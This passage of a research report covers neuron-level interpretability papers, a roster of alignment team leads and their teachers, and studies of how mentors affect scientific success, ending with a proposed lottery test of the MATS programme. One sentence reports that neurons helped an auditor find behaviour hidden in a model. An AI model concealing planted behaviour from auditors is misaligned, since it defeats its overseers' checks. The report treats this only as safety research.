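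Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed his essay with a technical paper on a different Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. The researchers are more cautious than Cammarata was in his essay and accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

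Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Most earlier work had looked at what makes a neuron fire, but they looked at what it then adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but its effect on the output is simple, since it adds the word "John" in both cases.

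In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which answered the objection that layers might represent the same concept in different ways. Another objection to studying neurons was that a model spreads each fact over many of them. It does, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

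This is the strongest support for Cammarata from Anthropic, where Olah works, but it is not a concession by Olah. Jasmine Shone was a fellow at Anthropic, and Lisa Dunlap had recently come from Berkeley. They published on the blog of Anthropic's alignment science group, not on the interpretability team's site.

The critics mainly question how useful it is to understand individual neurons, not whether it can be done. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Labeling every neuron would not refute him, because the labels would not explain how the neurons work together.

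The number of parts may be the biggest obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep, for each word or piece of a word, for its error to rise by no more than the 2.9% in Goodfire's paper. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest has so many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for each word, so people would have to rely on AI systems to read most of them.

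Nanda judges a method by whether it beats simpler ones on a real safety problem, and neurons have a mixed record by that standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had lost to probes at DeepMind. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model. They also need no labelled examples, which is an advantage when a problem is new.

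## How many leading alignment researchers had eminent teachers

A fair count requires choosing researchers by a rule that ignores who taught them, because individual examples can support either side of the argument. Olah became eminent after months of help from a well-known physicist, while Yudkowsky did so without a teacher.

### A roster chosen by job

The roster below lists people who have led the alignment, safety research or interpretability team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It also includes the founders of MIRI, CHAI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. It leaves out founders who did no alignment research, such as Brian and Sabine Atkins at MIRI, and people who led only part of a team.

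Some researchers are borderline cases. Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the successor to Superalignment. This count excludes Achiam because the team's job was to promote the company's mission. It also excludes Andrea Vallone, who according to Gizmodo led safety research on a single subject, mental health. It includes Sandhini Agarwal, who led AI safety teams at OpenAI according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment research for a few months after Leike left. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman then joined Anthropic too.

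The roster has 21 people, 13 of whom led a team at OpenAI, mostly because OpenAI has changed its leads so often. A company that kept one good lead for ten years would add only one name. The roster is also missing some leads, including Nanda's predecessor at Google DeepMind and whoever leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team with Leike. MATS's *Jan Leike* describes Leike as a co-lead of that team.

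A teacher counts as eminent in science if, when they taught the student, they had already won a national or international research prize, written a standard textbook or run a major laboratory. A teacher counts as eminent in alignment if they had by then held a job that would qualify them for this roster. "Unclear" means the teacher is unknown or their rank at the time is debatable.

| Person | Led or founded | Doctoral adviser | Earliest other mentor known | Eminent in science? | Eminent in alignment? |
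|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI team | William Bialek, Michael Berry | – | Yes | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and DeepMind teams | Ron Fedkiw | – | Yes | No |
| Chris Olah | OpenAI and Anthropic teams | No doctorate | Michael Nielsen | Yes | No |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI team, ARC | Umesh Vazirani | Scott Aaronson | Yes | No |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI and Anthropic teams | Marcus Hutter | – | Unclear | No |
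| Ryan Lowe | OpenAI team | Joelle Pineau | Possibly Christiano | Yes | Unclear |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI team | Geoffrey Hinton | – | Yes | No |
| John Schulman | OpenAI team | Pieter Abbeel | – | Yes | No |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI team | Filippo Menczer | – | Unclear | No |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI team | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sandhini Agarwal | OpenAI teams | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
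| Saachi Jain | OpenAI team | Aleksander Mądry | – | Yes | Unclear |
| Mia Glaese | OpenAI teams | Unknown | Possibly Irving | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anca Dragan | DeepMind team | Siddhartha Srinivasa | – | Unclear | No |
| Rohin Shah | DeepMind team | Russell, Dragan, Abbeel | – | Yes | Yes |
| Neel Nanda | DeepMind team | No doctorate | Daniel Filan, then Olah | No | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | No doctorate | None | No | No |
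| Stuart Russell | CHAI | Michael Genesereth | – | Unclear | No |
| Beth Barnes | METR | No doctorate | Christiano | No | Yes |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | No doctorate | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI | Russell | Zoubin Ghahramani | Yes | Yes |

Lowe's entry is unclear because he worked on the 2020 summarising paper while Christiano led the team, but a shared author list does not show that Christiano taught him. Jain's entry is unclear because Mądry, Jain's adviser, was running OpenAI's Preparedness team by the time Jain finished, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was an alignment job.

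### About half, or most

| The person had a teacher eminent in | If every unclear case is a no | If every unclear case is a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 of 21 (48%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Alignment | 4 of 21 (19%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Either | 12 of 21 (57%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |

The roster, the judgments and the arithmetic are original to this report, and 21 people are too few for a statistical test. Someone with different views about who is eminent would get different numbers. For example, Abbeel and Mądry had won mainly early-career prizes when they taught Schulman and Jain, respectively. Excluding such prizes would lower the first figure from 48% to 38%.

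The true share for science is probably well below 86%. People tend to mention a famous supervisor, so an unmentioned teacher is less likely to be famous. If the four people with no firmly established teacher (Heidecke, Agarwal, Glaese and Shlegeris) never had an eminent one, the share is at most 67%. That is still somewhere near the 52% that Zuckerman found among American Nobel laureates. At least five of the 21 have no doctorate, but three of them had a teacher who was eminent in one sense or the other.

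The share for alignment is low partly because of timing. Eleven of the 21 had largely finished learning to do research by about 2016, when CHAI and OpenAI's first safety team were just starting, and none of them had a teacher who already led alignment research. Of the other ten, four clearly had such a teacher, and for six it is unclear. The teachers of those four were Russell, Christiano and Olah.

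A broader rule would raise this share. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists seven safety groups at that company alone. Counting the leads of such groups would add Hubinger, who was Christiano's intern, and Arthur Conmy, who was Nanda's student. Many people who now lead small groups are young enough to have had an alignment researcher as a teacher.

So the first half of Collins's prediction, that most leading researchers had an eminent teacher, holds if either kind of eminence counts, and may hold even if only scientific eminence does. A list of leaders isn't enough to test the second half, that they had an eminent teacher more often than less eminent colleagues did. Studies of Nobel laureates have had the same problem, even with much better records.

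### A family tree of 696 laureates

*The Nobel family* (Tol, 2024) traces the teachers of all 727 people who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics. It reports that 696 of them (96%) belong to a single teacher-student family tree. Of these, 668 descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a professor of medicine in seventeenth-century Basel.

Stupanus probably didn't pass on the ability to win a Nobel Prize. The tree is 33 generations deep and goes back to Erasmus, who was born in 1466. If every scholar trains two others, the first has over a million descendants in the twentieth generation. Real trees grow less regularly, and their branches often rejoin, but anyone who taught a few successful teachers centuries ago will have an enormous number of descendants.

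Tol's method also made connections likely. He kept adding a laureate's academic ancestors until he reached the main tree, and settled for four generations only if he could find no connection. He did not do this for scientists who never won, but if he had, most of them would probably have joined the tree too. His earlier work, *Rise of the Kniesians* (2020), supports this, because most candidates for the economics prize belonged to the main tree along with the winners.

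A researcher can have many eminent academic ancestors without having had an eminent teacher. Craig Mello, who shared the 2006 Nobel Prize in medicine, has 51 laureates among his academic ancestors, more than anyone else, but none of his own teachers had won. He would therefore be the strongest case for the lineage theory if we counted ancestors, but a case against it if we counted teachers.

Direct ties are more informative, and Tol found 360 teacher-student pairs in which both were laureates. He advises ambitious young researchers to find an excellent mentor, preferably a laureate or someone likely to become one. But he also writes that he cannot tell "clusters of excellence from nepotism", so this advice is only a guess. Following it would help if laureates teach well or get prizes for their students, but would help little if they merely pick people who would have won anyway.

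### Laureates and 57,429 other scientists

Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, added the comparison group that Tol's tree lacks. They took the ties between doctoral students and advisers from the Academic Family Tree, a volunteer-built database that Sun and colleagues also used, and kept the largest connected network of scientists, which contained 402 laureates and 57,429 other people.

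That network included 85% of the laureates and 71% of all people in the data, so laureates were only slightly more likely to be connected.

Chariker and colleagues then counted the laureates among each person's academic ancestors, adjusting for how many ancestors the database recorded. To see what chance alone would produce, they kept the teacher-student ties fixed, reassigned the prizes at random 1,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. Real laureates had more laureate ancestors than other scientists, and a result as strong came up in only about three of every 1,000 random assignments. Laureates also had more laureates among their students and their students' students.

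The typical laureate had slightly fewer recorded ancestors than the typical non-laureate, 7.5 against 9, which suggests that better records don't explain the difference, even though volunteers have more reason to look up a famous scientist's ancestors. Volunteers might still have taken more care over links between two famous people, which these totals would not show.

Differences between subjects are a more serious problem. The network covered several centuries and included zoologists and other scientists in fields where Nobel Prizes are rare. A chemist born in 1920 is more likely than a zoologist to have a laureate as an adviser and also more likely to win a prize, even if advisers make no difference. Assigning prizes at random across the whole network does not account for this. The only dates in the database were those of the laureates' prizes, so the researchers could not easily have compared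 people of the same generation.

The pattern is also weaker than the family trees suggest, since 260 of the 402 laureates (65%) had neither an adviser nor a doctoral student who won. Zuckerman's 52% is higher than these figures would suggest, probably in part because she also counted postdoctoral work and junior collaboration. In alignment research, counting only doctoral advisers would likewise exclude Nielsen as a teacher of Olah and Christiano as a teacher of Barnes.

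### Economists who could have won

A closer comparison would be between winners and people who might well have won instead. Tol did this for economics. He listed the laureates and other economists whose work seemed good enough to win. He chose these others mostly by citations, but added some on his own judgment. For each year from 1970 to 2021, he took everyone on the list who was alive, over 40 and yet to win. He then tested whether being close to earlier laureates made someone more likely to win that year.

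Tol measured closeness by giving an economist one point for each teacher who had won, half a point for each teacher's teacher who had won, a third of a point for the generation before, and so on. An economist with one laureate teacher and one laureate three generations back would get 1⅓ points. He then scaled the scores so that the closest candidate each year got 1.

*Nobel students beget Nobel professors*, the July 2022 version, found that having a laureate among their teachers made no significant difference to candidates' chances of winning. The March 2023 revision, *Nobel begets Nobel*, found that it made winning significantly less likely. Tol had changed several things in between, including the list of candidates, but the important change seems to be a new measure of how many of a candidate's fellow students had already won. When he left this measure out, the estimated effect of having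 a laureate teacher became positive again, but too uncertain to mean much.

The negative result comes from comparing candidates whose fellow students were equally successful. If a good teacher produces several winners, controlling for the fellow students' prizes removes part of the teacher's effect, so the result doesn't show that laureates are bad teachers. The July result seems the better guide to the question here, and it gives no evidence of an effect in either direction.

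Both versions also start from people who had already done outstanding work. A teacher might matter a great deal in getting someone that far and very little afterwards. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be:

| | Students | Became candidates | Won | Winners among candidates | Winners among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by a laureate | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Taught by someone else | 10,000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.12% |

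Following all the students would show that those with laureate teachers won about four times as often, but looking only at candidates would make a laureate teacher seem like a slight disadvantage. Tol accepts this point in a later article for the London School of Economics, writing that studying under a laureate presumably improves the chance of being considered in the first place.

The clearest finding in both versions is that economists were much more likely to win the Nobel if one of their students already had. Wassily Leontief won in 1973, three years after his student Paul Samuelson. A tree that ignored dates would record Samuelson as the student of a laureate, although Leontief did not yet have the prize when he taught him. The same mistake would count Hinton as already eminent in alignment when he taught Sutskever.

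### Whom to compare the leaders with

We don't know how often ordinary alignment researchers had eminent teachers, but there is reason to think they often did. Russell advised at least ten of CHAI's 21 listed graduates, and most of those ten do not lead a team or organisation. By the roster's standard, all ten had a teacher who was eminent in science. Nearly all also had a teacher who was eminent in alignment, except any who finished before CHAI existed.

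Newcomers now get such teachers even more easily. Nanda, who is on the roster, has alone mentored nearly a tenth of MATS participants, and other MATS mentors would add to that share. If half of all recent newcomers have had an eminent alignment teacher, it would be unremarkable for four of the ten later leaders on the roster to have had one, but striking if the true figure were nine or ten. The roster isn't complete enough to show which figure is right.

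A useful comparison would start with everyone who entered the field in the same few years from similar places, before anyone knew who would succeed. The group could be everyone who published an alignment paper in 2018 and had published at most one before, or an early MATS cohort together with the applicants it narrowly turned down. Researchers would record each person's teachers and the teachers' standing at the time, then look up, or wait to see, who came to lead a team. They should put as much effort into finding the teachers of obscure people as those of famous people, ideally by asking everyone the same questions. Otherwise, someone who left the field and didn't answer an email could be mistaken for someone who never had a mentor.

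I would least trust comparisons with machine learning researchers in general or with everyone who has applied to an AI safety programme.

Most people in the first group never tried to do alignment research, and many in the second had little chance of leading a team no matter who taught them. Comparing the leaders with either group would therefore overstate how much their teachers mattered.

The study would also need many more than 21 leaders. Suppose half of the leaders had an eminent teacher and 30% of their less eminent colleagues did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 93 people in each group, or nearly 60 leaders if they compared each one with four colleagues. Alignment research may soon have that many team leads, especially counting those who run small groups.

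## Whether teachers cause success, and whether loyal students do best

Researchers who study science as a whole have records of tens of thousands of teachers and students, so they can make comparisons that a list of 21 alignment leaders is too short to support. Their studies offer evidence on whether teachers cause their students' success and whether students do better when they stay close to their teacher's subject.

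### Students of future prizewinners

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi made the most ambitious attempt to separate the effects of teaching from those of selection. They followed 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017.

Ma and colleagues compared mentors who looked alike when the students chose them. They grouped mentors who had the same discipline and gender and were similar on nine other attributes, including citations, research topics, university rank and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students couldn't have known who that would be, so the researchers reasoned that all the mentors in a group should have attracted equally talented students. The future winner had an extra ability, to do and present prizewinning research, which only that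 mentor's own students could learn from them.

Students who graduated before their mentor won a prize were 5.2 times as likely as students of the matched mentors to win a prize themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The advantage was just as large for students who graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize.

A regression reduced the first figure to 2.1 and the second to 1.4 after adjusting for differences between the students, such as how often other scientists cited them and whether they had a prizewinning co-author. As with Tol's economists, such adjustments can remove part of a good teacher's effect. So 2.1 could be too low if the students were equally able to begin with, and too high if they weren't.

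Ma and colleagues offer several signs that the two groups were comparable. Both got first jobs at universities of similar rank, with about 5% in the top tier and 65% in the second. A sample of the students showed no significant difference in IQ. Early in their careers, the future prizewinners' students received fewer citations than the others, 28 a year compared with 37, and they overtook them only about ten years after graduating.

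This late reversal counts against simple selection for talent, because the extra talent would have to stay hidden from employers and readers for a decade. Students who would rather spend years on a hard problem than publish quickly may look for mentors who work the same way, and that kind of selection fits the reversal better. Some students can also recognize a mentor's promise when it is missing from a database, as Zuckerman's future laureates showed.

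Reputation would also produce a late reversal, because a student who graduated ten years before the mentor's prize can still benefit from the mentor's nominations afterwards. In *The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science*, Ma and Uzzi (2018) found that 74% of 2,034 prizewinners belonged to a single network of advisers, students and co-authors. These winners are well placed to recommend one another. It would help to know whether students usually pull ahead before their mentor's prize, which would favour teaching, or after it, which would favour reputation.

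Students can also contribute to their mentors' success. Some mentors win prizes for work that a student did with them, and the same work may later win the student a prize. Matching mentors on their records up to the year of the prize can't rule this out. The study makes it hard to believe that eminent teachers simply attract students with better grades and more papers, but it doesn't show whether the students gained skill or sponsorship.

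### German mathematics after the dismissals

A cleaner test would look at students who lost good teachers for reasons unrelated to the students. This happened in Germany in 1933, when the Nazi government expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from the universities. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsions to study all 690 people who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938.

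The universities dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. These 41 had produced almost half of the field's work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and Berlin five of 13, while many departments lost nobody. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics at Göttingen was doing without Jewish influence, Hilbert answered that there was really no mathematics left there.

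Waldinger scored each professor by citations to papers from 1925 to 1932 and averaged the scores within each department. He then compared the change in students' results after 1933 between departments whose average fell and other departments. The comparison uses only changes over time, so it isn't biased by Göttingen always having had better students than most places. Some departments lost professors who scored below the department's average, which raised that average and helped him separate the quality of a department from its size.

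| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in department quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These large effects are the best evidence here that good surroundings cause success. Their main weakness is that students could move between universities, and German students did so about once on average. If the best students left the damaged departments or stopped enrolling in them, the estimates would overstate the effects.

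The study provides less evidence about individual teachers. Times Higher Education reported in 2010 that students of highly cited professors had suffered most, but Waldinger's measure covers the whole department, not each student's own adviser. A student at Göttingen lost lectures, seminars and other professors to talk to, and perhaps a supervisor. Students also lost sponsors, since a professor in exile could do little to get anyone a chair in Germany. Training probably explains more of the effect on dissertations than of the effect on professorships, although a well-connected professor could also help students publish in journals.

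Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of local colleagues had no effect on how much established professors produced, though having good co-authors did. So people seem to benefit most from having strong researchers nearby while they are still learning, before they have contacts elsewhere. This supports counting only the teachers a student had before doing their major work.

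Selection alone can still explain some results. In *Fast Track or Failure*, Van Ours and Ridder found that economics doctoral students at three Dutch universities were more likely to finish if they had more productive supervisors. They attributed this to productive supervisors attracting and choosing better students, and found no sign that the supervisors themselves made a difference. Finishing a doctorate is much easier than becoming a professor, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A supervisor's research record may matter little for finishing a thesis but more for what the student does next.

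### Busy teachers and second teachers

If eminent teachers pass something on in person, students should gain less when the teacher has less time for them. If students benefit from the teacher's reputation instead, those who train late in the teacher's career should gain most, because the teacher is usually best known then, though also busiest.

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It measured success by how many doctoral students each person trained, a number that tends to rise with publications and is much higher for members of the National Academy of Sciences. To see what chance would produce, it randomly reassigned students to teachers 1,000 times, keeping everyone's graduation date and number of students the same.

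When a mentor trained ten or more students, those taught in the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, and those taught in the last third trained 31% fewer. Students whose mentors trained only one or two people did best, training 37% more than expected.

Reputation alone doesn't easily explain this, because a famous mathematician's last students did worst, even though their teacher was most famous by then. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that mentors may give each student less as their careers go on, but they also suggest that ambitious students may seek out such mentors early in the mentors' careers. Ma and colleagues likewise found that students did worse if their mentor had more students or had already taught many before them. Biomedical research may differ, because trainees there were slightly more likely to get independent positions when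 their postdoctoral mentor was older.

The disadvantage of crowding is clearer in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, by Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022). They defined a student's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years of the student's graduation, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest. They counted people as surviving in academia if they trained at least one student within 25 years. By the 1990s, the survival rate in chemistry, neuroscience and physics was 30% to 40% lower for students from big groups.

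Yet the survivors from big groups had more citations and more students than the survivors from small ones. To see how both findings can be true, suppose 50 of 100 students from small groups survive and average 20 citations a year, while 30 of 100 from big groups survive and average 25. Anyone who looks only at established scientists will think big groups are better. But if those who leave get no citations, the average for everyone who started is 10 in the small groups and 7.5 in the big ones.

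Many scientists have a second teacher, which makes it harder to credit either one. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists who had both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. They measured how similar the trainees' and mentors' research was by comparing the wording of their abstracts. Trainees were more likely to train others later if their two mentors worked on different things and their own early papers resembled the work of both. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the graduate mentor.

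This result fits Burt's expectation that people gain by connecting separate groups. It also suggests the benefit comes from learning each mentor's subject well enough to use it, not just from knowing two sets of people. But the strategy is risky. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) looked at 95,502 scientists, mostly mathematicians, and found that those with several supervisors trained more students on average. Students whose supervisors came from very different backgrounds were more likely to train many people, and also more likely to train none.

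### How far to move from the teacher's subject

Collins expects the most successful students to break away from their teachers, whereas success based on reputation would favor those who stay close. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this question, covers more than 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and its results fall between the two predictions.

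For each pair, the researchers mapped all the papers either person had written and linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. Suppose a student wrote papers A and B and the mentor wrote paper M. If a later paper cites both A and M, they are one step apart. If another cites both A and B, but none cites both B and M, then B is two steps from M. The student's average distance from the mentor is therefore 1.5. This average measures *topic divergence*, how much a student's research subjects differ from the mentor's.

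In all three fields, students' lifetime citations rose with distance from their mentor up to a point and then fell. But rarely cited papers have few links, so an unsuccessful student could look distant for that reason alone. The researchers therefore also compared the meaning of titles and abstracts, which doesn't depend on citations, and found the same pattern.

They also divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, on which the mentor published most, and secondary ones. Students who eventually surpassed their mentors tended to start in the secondary topics and add new ones later. In chemistry, 37% of all students earned more citations than their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics but not in the primary ones, and about 3% did so in the primary ones. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since a mentor who has written little on a topic is easier to overtake. Still, a mentor's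 side interest may be a good place to start, because the mentor knows enough to help but hasn't already taken the best problems.

Ma and colleagues found no such peak. In their data, students were more likely to win prizes the further their topics were from their mentor's. But they fitted only a straight line, which can't show a peak even if there is one. Suppose students who stay close average 100 citations, those who move a moderate distance 160, and those who move far away 130. If only a tenth of students move far away, the best-fitting straight line still slopes upwards.

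The two studies also measured different kinds of success. Originality may help more in winning prizes than in being cited, and a new subject often has fewer people to cite the work. So the best distance could be greater for winning a prize than for being cited.

| Study | People compared | Measure of success | What went with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Students of matched mentors | Prizes and academy membership | Greater distance from the mentor's topics |
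| Xing and colleagues | Scientists with careers of 30 years or more | Lifetime citations | Moderate distance |
| Liénard and colleagues | Life scientists with two mentors | Training someone of their own | Early work close to both mentors |

Taken together, all three suggest that closeness helps a beginner stay in research and distance helps an established scientist stand out. Success may also come before the distance, since a well-known scientist can more easily get money for an unfamiliar subject. Neither Ma nor Xing can show that a particular student would have done better by moving.

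Writing many papers with the mentor was also associated with less success in both studies. Ma and colleagues measured the share of a student's papers that included the mentor, which can mislead. Someone who writes five papers with an adviser and then stops publishing has a share of 100%, while someone who writes those five and 95 more without the adviser has a share of 5%. The joint papers didn't make the first person less successful.

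Xing and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting joint papers and adjusting for how much each student published. In chemistry and neuroscience, students who kept writing with their mentor after the first five years had fewer citations in the long run. In physics, the students with fewer citations were those who wrote too much with their mentor during the first five years. In all three fields, students gained from working with the mentor's other collaborators. This is some evidence for the role of reputation and contacts, because it suggests that students do better if they become independent of their mentor but keep working with the mentor's collaborators.

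The study's greatest limitation is that it examined long careers, so it leaves out students who went out on their own, failed and left science. If going out on one's own is risky, as the results on dissimilar supervisors suggest, the best distance for someone choosing today is probably shorter than the curve implies.

Distance in topic is also a poor measure of disagreement. Aristotle wrote about many of Plato's subjects while rejecting his answers, and a student can move to a new subject without questioning the teacher's assumptions. The studies therefore support Collins only in part, because they show that close followers rarely do best but don't show that rebels do best.

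### Company teams and short programmes

Waldinger's results suggest that newcomers gain from good surroundings while they are learning, and this seems as likely to hold for a team at Google DeepMind as for a mathematics department. Alignment research has also had shocks, such as OpenAI dissolving its Superalignment team in 2024, and someone could compare that team's junior members with those of teams that survived. The comparison would be weaker than the German one, because people at OpenAI could follow Leike to Anthropic.

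A doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week over five years gets roughly 250 hours of meetings, while Nanda's students at MATS get 18 hours in 12 weeks. So much less teaching probably has a smaller effect, unless most of the benefit comes from the first few conversations.

Timing is a more serious obstacle, because the future prizewinners' students looked worse than their rivals for about ten years, and most alignment researchers haven't been in the field that long. A study of MATS alumni today could favour the wrong mentors if the best ones teach people to take on slow, difficult problems.

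The results on group size are harder to apply, because people who never train a student are counted as having left academia. A researcher at Anthropic can do excellent work for decades without supervising anyone. The disadvantage of writing with one's mentor may not apply either, because the long author lists on company papers often include the team lead.

Topic divergence also assumes that the teacher keeps working on the same subject. Alignment researchers sometimes change direction within a year or two, and the teacher may move before the student does. A student who kept working on ambitious interpretability after Nanda gave it up would be far from Nanda's current work while still loyal to what he taught. Cammarata would look loyal to Olah by topic because he still studies neurons, but he has rejected a central part of what they once believed.

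The most useful lesson for a newcomer is probably to start near a mentor's side interests and branch out later. This advice is tentative because the evidence comes from fields where people publish for decades and citations are a reasonable sign of success. An alignment researcher may care more about whether a method makes AI systems safer, and nobody has measured how distance from a teacher affects that.

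### Learning from mentors without deferring to them

Alignment researchers have debated whether newcomers show a different kind of loyalty by believing too much of what their mentors tell them. Critics of programmes such as MATS have said that participants might adopt a mentor's assumptions without examining them. If ten students take their view of AI risk from one mentor, their agreement is not independent evidence for that view.

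MATS replied in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) that it tells participants to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without having to accept that view. A month into the main part of the programme, participants had to write a plan describing the danger they wanted to reduce and how their project would help. MATS also mixed students of different mentors in its housing and discussion groups. Several people had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

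These precautions are sensible, but being able to switch mentors doesn't show that those who stayed were thinking for themselves. MATS also noted that participants spent far more time with one another than with their mentors. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported on a later round, in which 20 mentors taught 63 people. Participants rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, but only 38% named it as the most valuable part of the program, which should make deference less of a problem and a strong teaching effect less likely.

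Deference has some benefits. A beginner who ignores experienced people will probably learn from other beginners instead and repeat mistakes that a mentor could have quickly pointed out. Few people start with the judgment needed to choose a research problem. If a mentor thinks that making models more robust matters for safety, a newcomer may rush into a project on a different kind of robustness than the mentor meant, because the mentor's reasons involve many considerations the newcomer has never heard.

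The LessWrong user TsviBT makes a subtler objection in *Dangers of deference*, which is that an opinion someone holds only because an expert holds it tends not to work like a real belief. The person can't use it to make good plans and doesn't know which new facts should change it. TsviBT accepts that people should use information from others, but wants them to give substantial weight to what they can see for themselves.

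Both sides can be right if beginners defer to mentors about what to work on first but not about what to believe. A student could take the mentor's project, ask why it matters, and keep asking until the reasons make sense or turn out to be wrong. This would fit the pattern of working close to mentors early and moving away later. Separating the two is hard in practice, as Soares's students at MIRI found when they could no longer tell their own ideas from his.

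### A test with near-miss applicants

Mentoring programmes could find out how much they help by tracking the applicants they narrowly reject and comparing them with those they narrowly accept. MATS is well placed to do this. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many strong applicants, the last person a mentor accepts is probably very similar to the first one they reject.

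A good version of the test would work like this:

1. Each mentor ranks the finalists and marks a few on either side of the cut-off as too close to call.
2. MATS draws lots among these people to decide who gets the places. Without a lottery, researchers could still compare those just above and just below the line, but the mentor's slight preference might reflect a real difference.
3. Before the programme starts and again a year later, everyone in the draw writes a short research proposal. Judges score the proposals without knowing who wrote them or who got a place.
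4. For at least five years, researchers track everyone's jobs, papers and other mentors.

The proposals would help to separate skill from reputation. If those who got a place write better proposals, they have learned something. If their proposals are no better but they get better jobs, the programme's name or contacts probably explain the difference in jobs.

Suppose 20% of those who miss out and 35% of those who get a place are doing alignment research at a leading organisation three years later. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Four rounds would be enough if each of 20 mentors supplied two people to each group in every round. With two rounds a year, MATS could fill the groups in two years, but would have to wait longer for the three-year results.

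This would measure the effect of the whole programme, including the office, the pay and the other participants. Testing the lineage theory requires comparing an eminent mentor with a less eminent one. Some people who narrowly miss a place with Nanda find another mentor at MATS, so they get nearly everything else the programme offers. A lottery for places with the best-known mentors, with the losers assigned to less-known ones, would come closer to testing the theory than any research on Nobel laureates has.

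Applicants who were narrowly rejected would be an imperfect comparison group. Mentors would help some of them anyway, and others would join a rival programme. A few might give up after being rejected, which would make MATS look better than it is. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. Someone who would have succeeded anyway may gain very little from a mentor, while a weaker applicant might gain a great deal or be unable to keep up.

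To study loyalty, mentors could use the same lottery to decide which students begin with a project the mentor suggests and which begin with their own idea. If the first group does better after a year and the second catches up after three, deferring at the start would look like a good way to learn. If the first group is still working on the mentor's ideas after three years and has produced nothing new, the case against deference would be much stronger.

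## What students acquire besides stated ideas

Anyone can read a teacher's papers without meeting the teacher, so personal contact matters only if it passes on something the papers leave out. That could be practical skill, research taste, a sense of when a result is finished, confidence, contacts, money, or beliefs about how dangerous AI will be and how soon. Some of these improve a student's research, while others mainly help them get hired.

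### Bicycles, diagnoses and lasers

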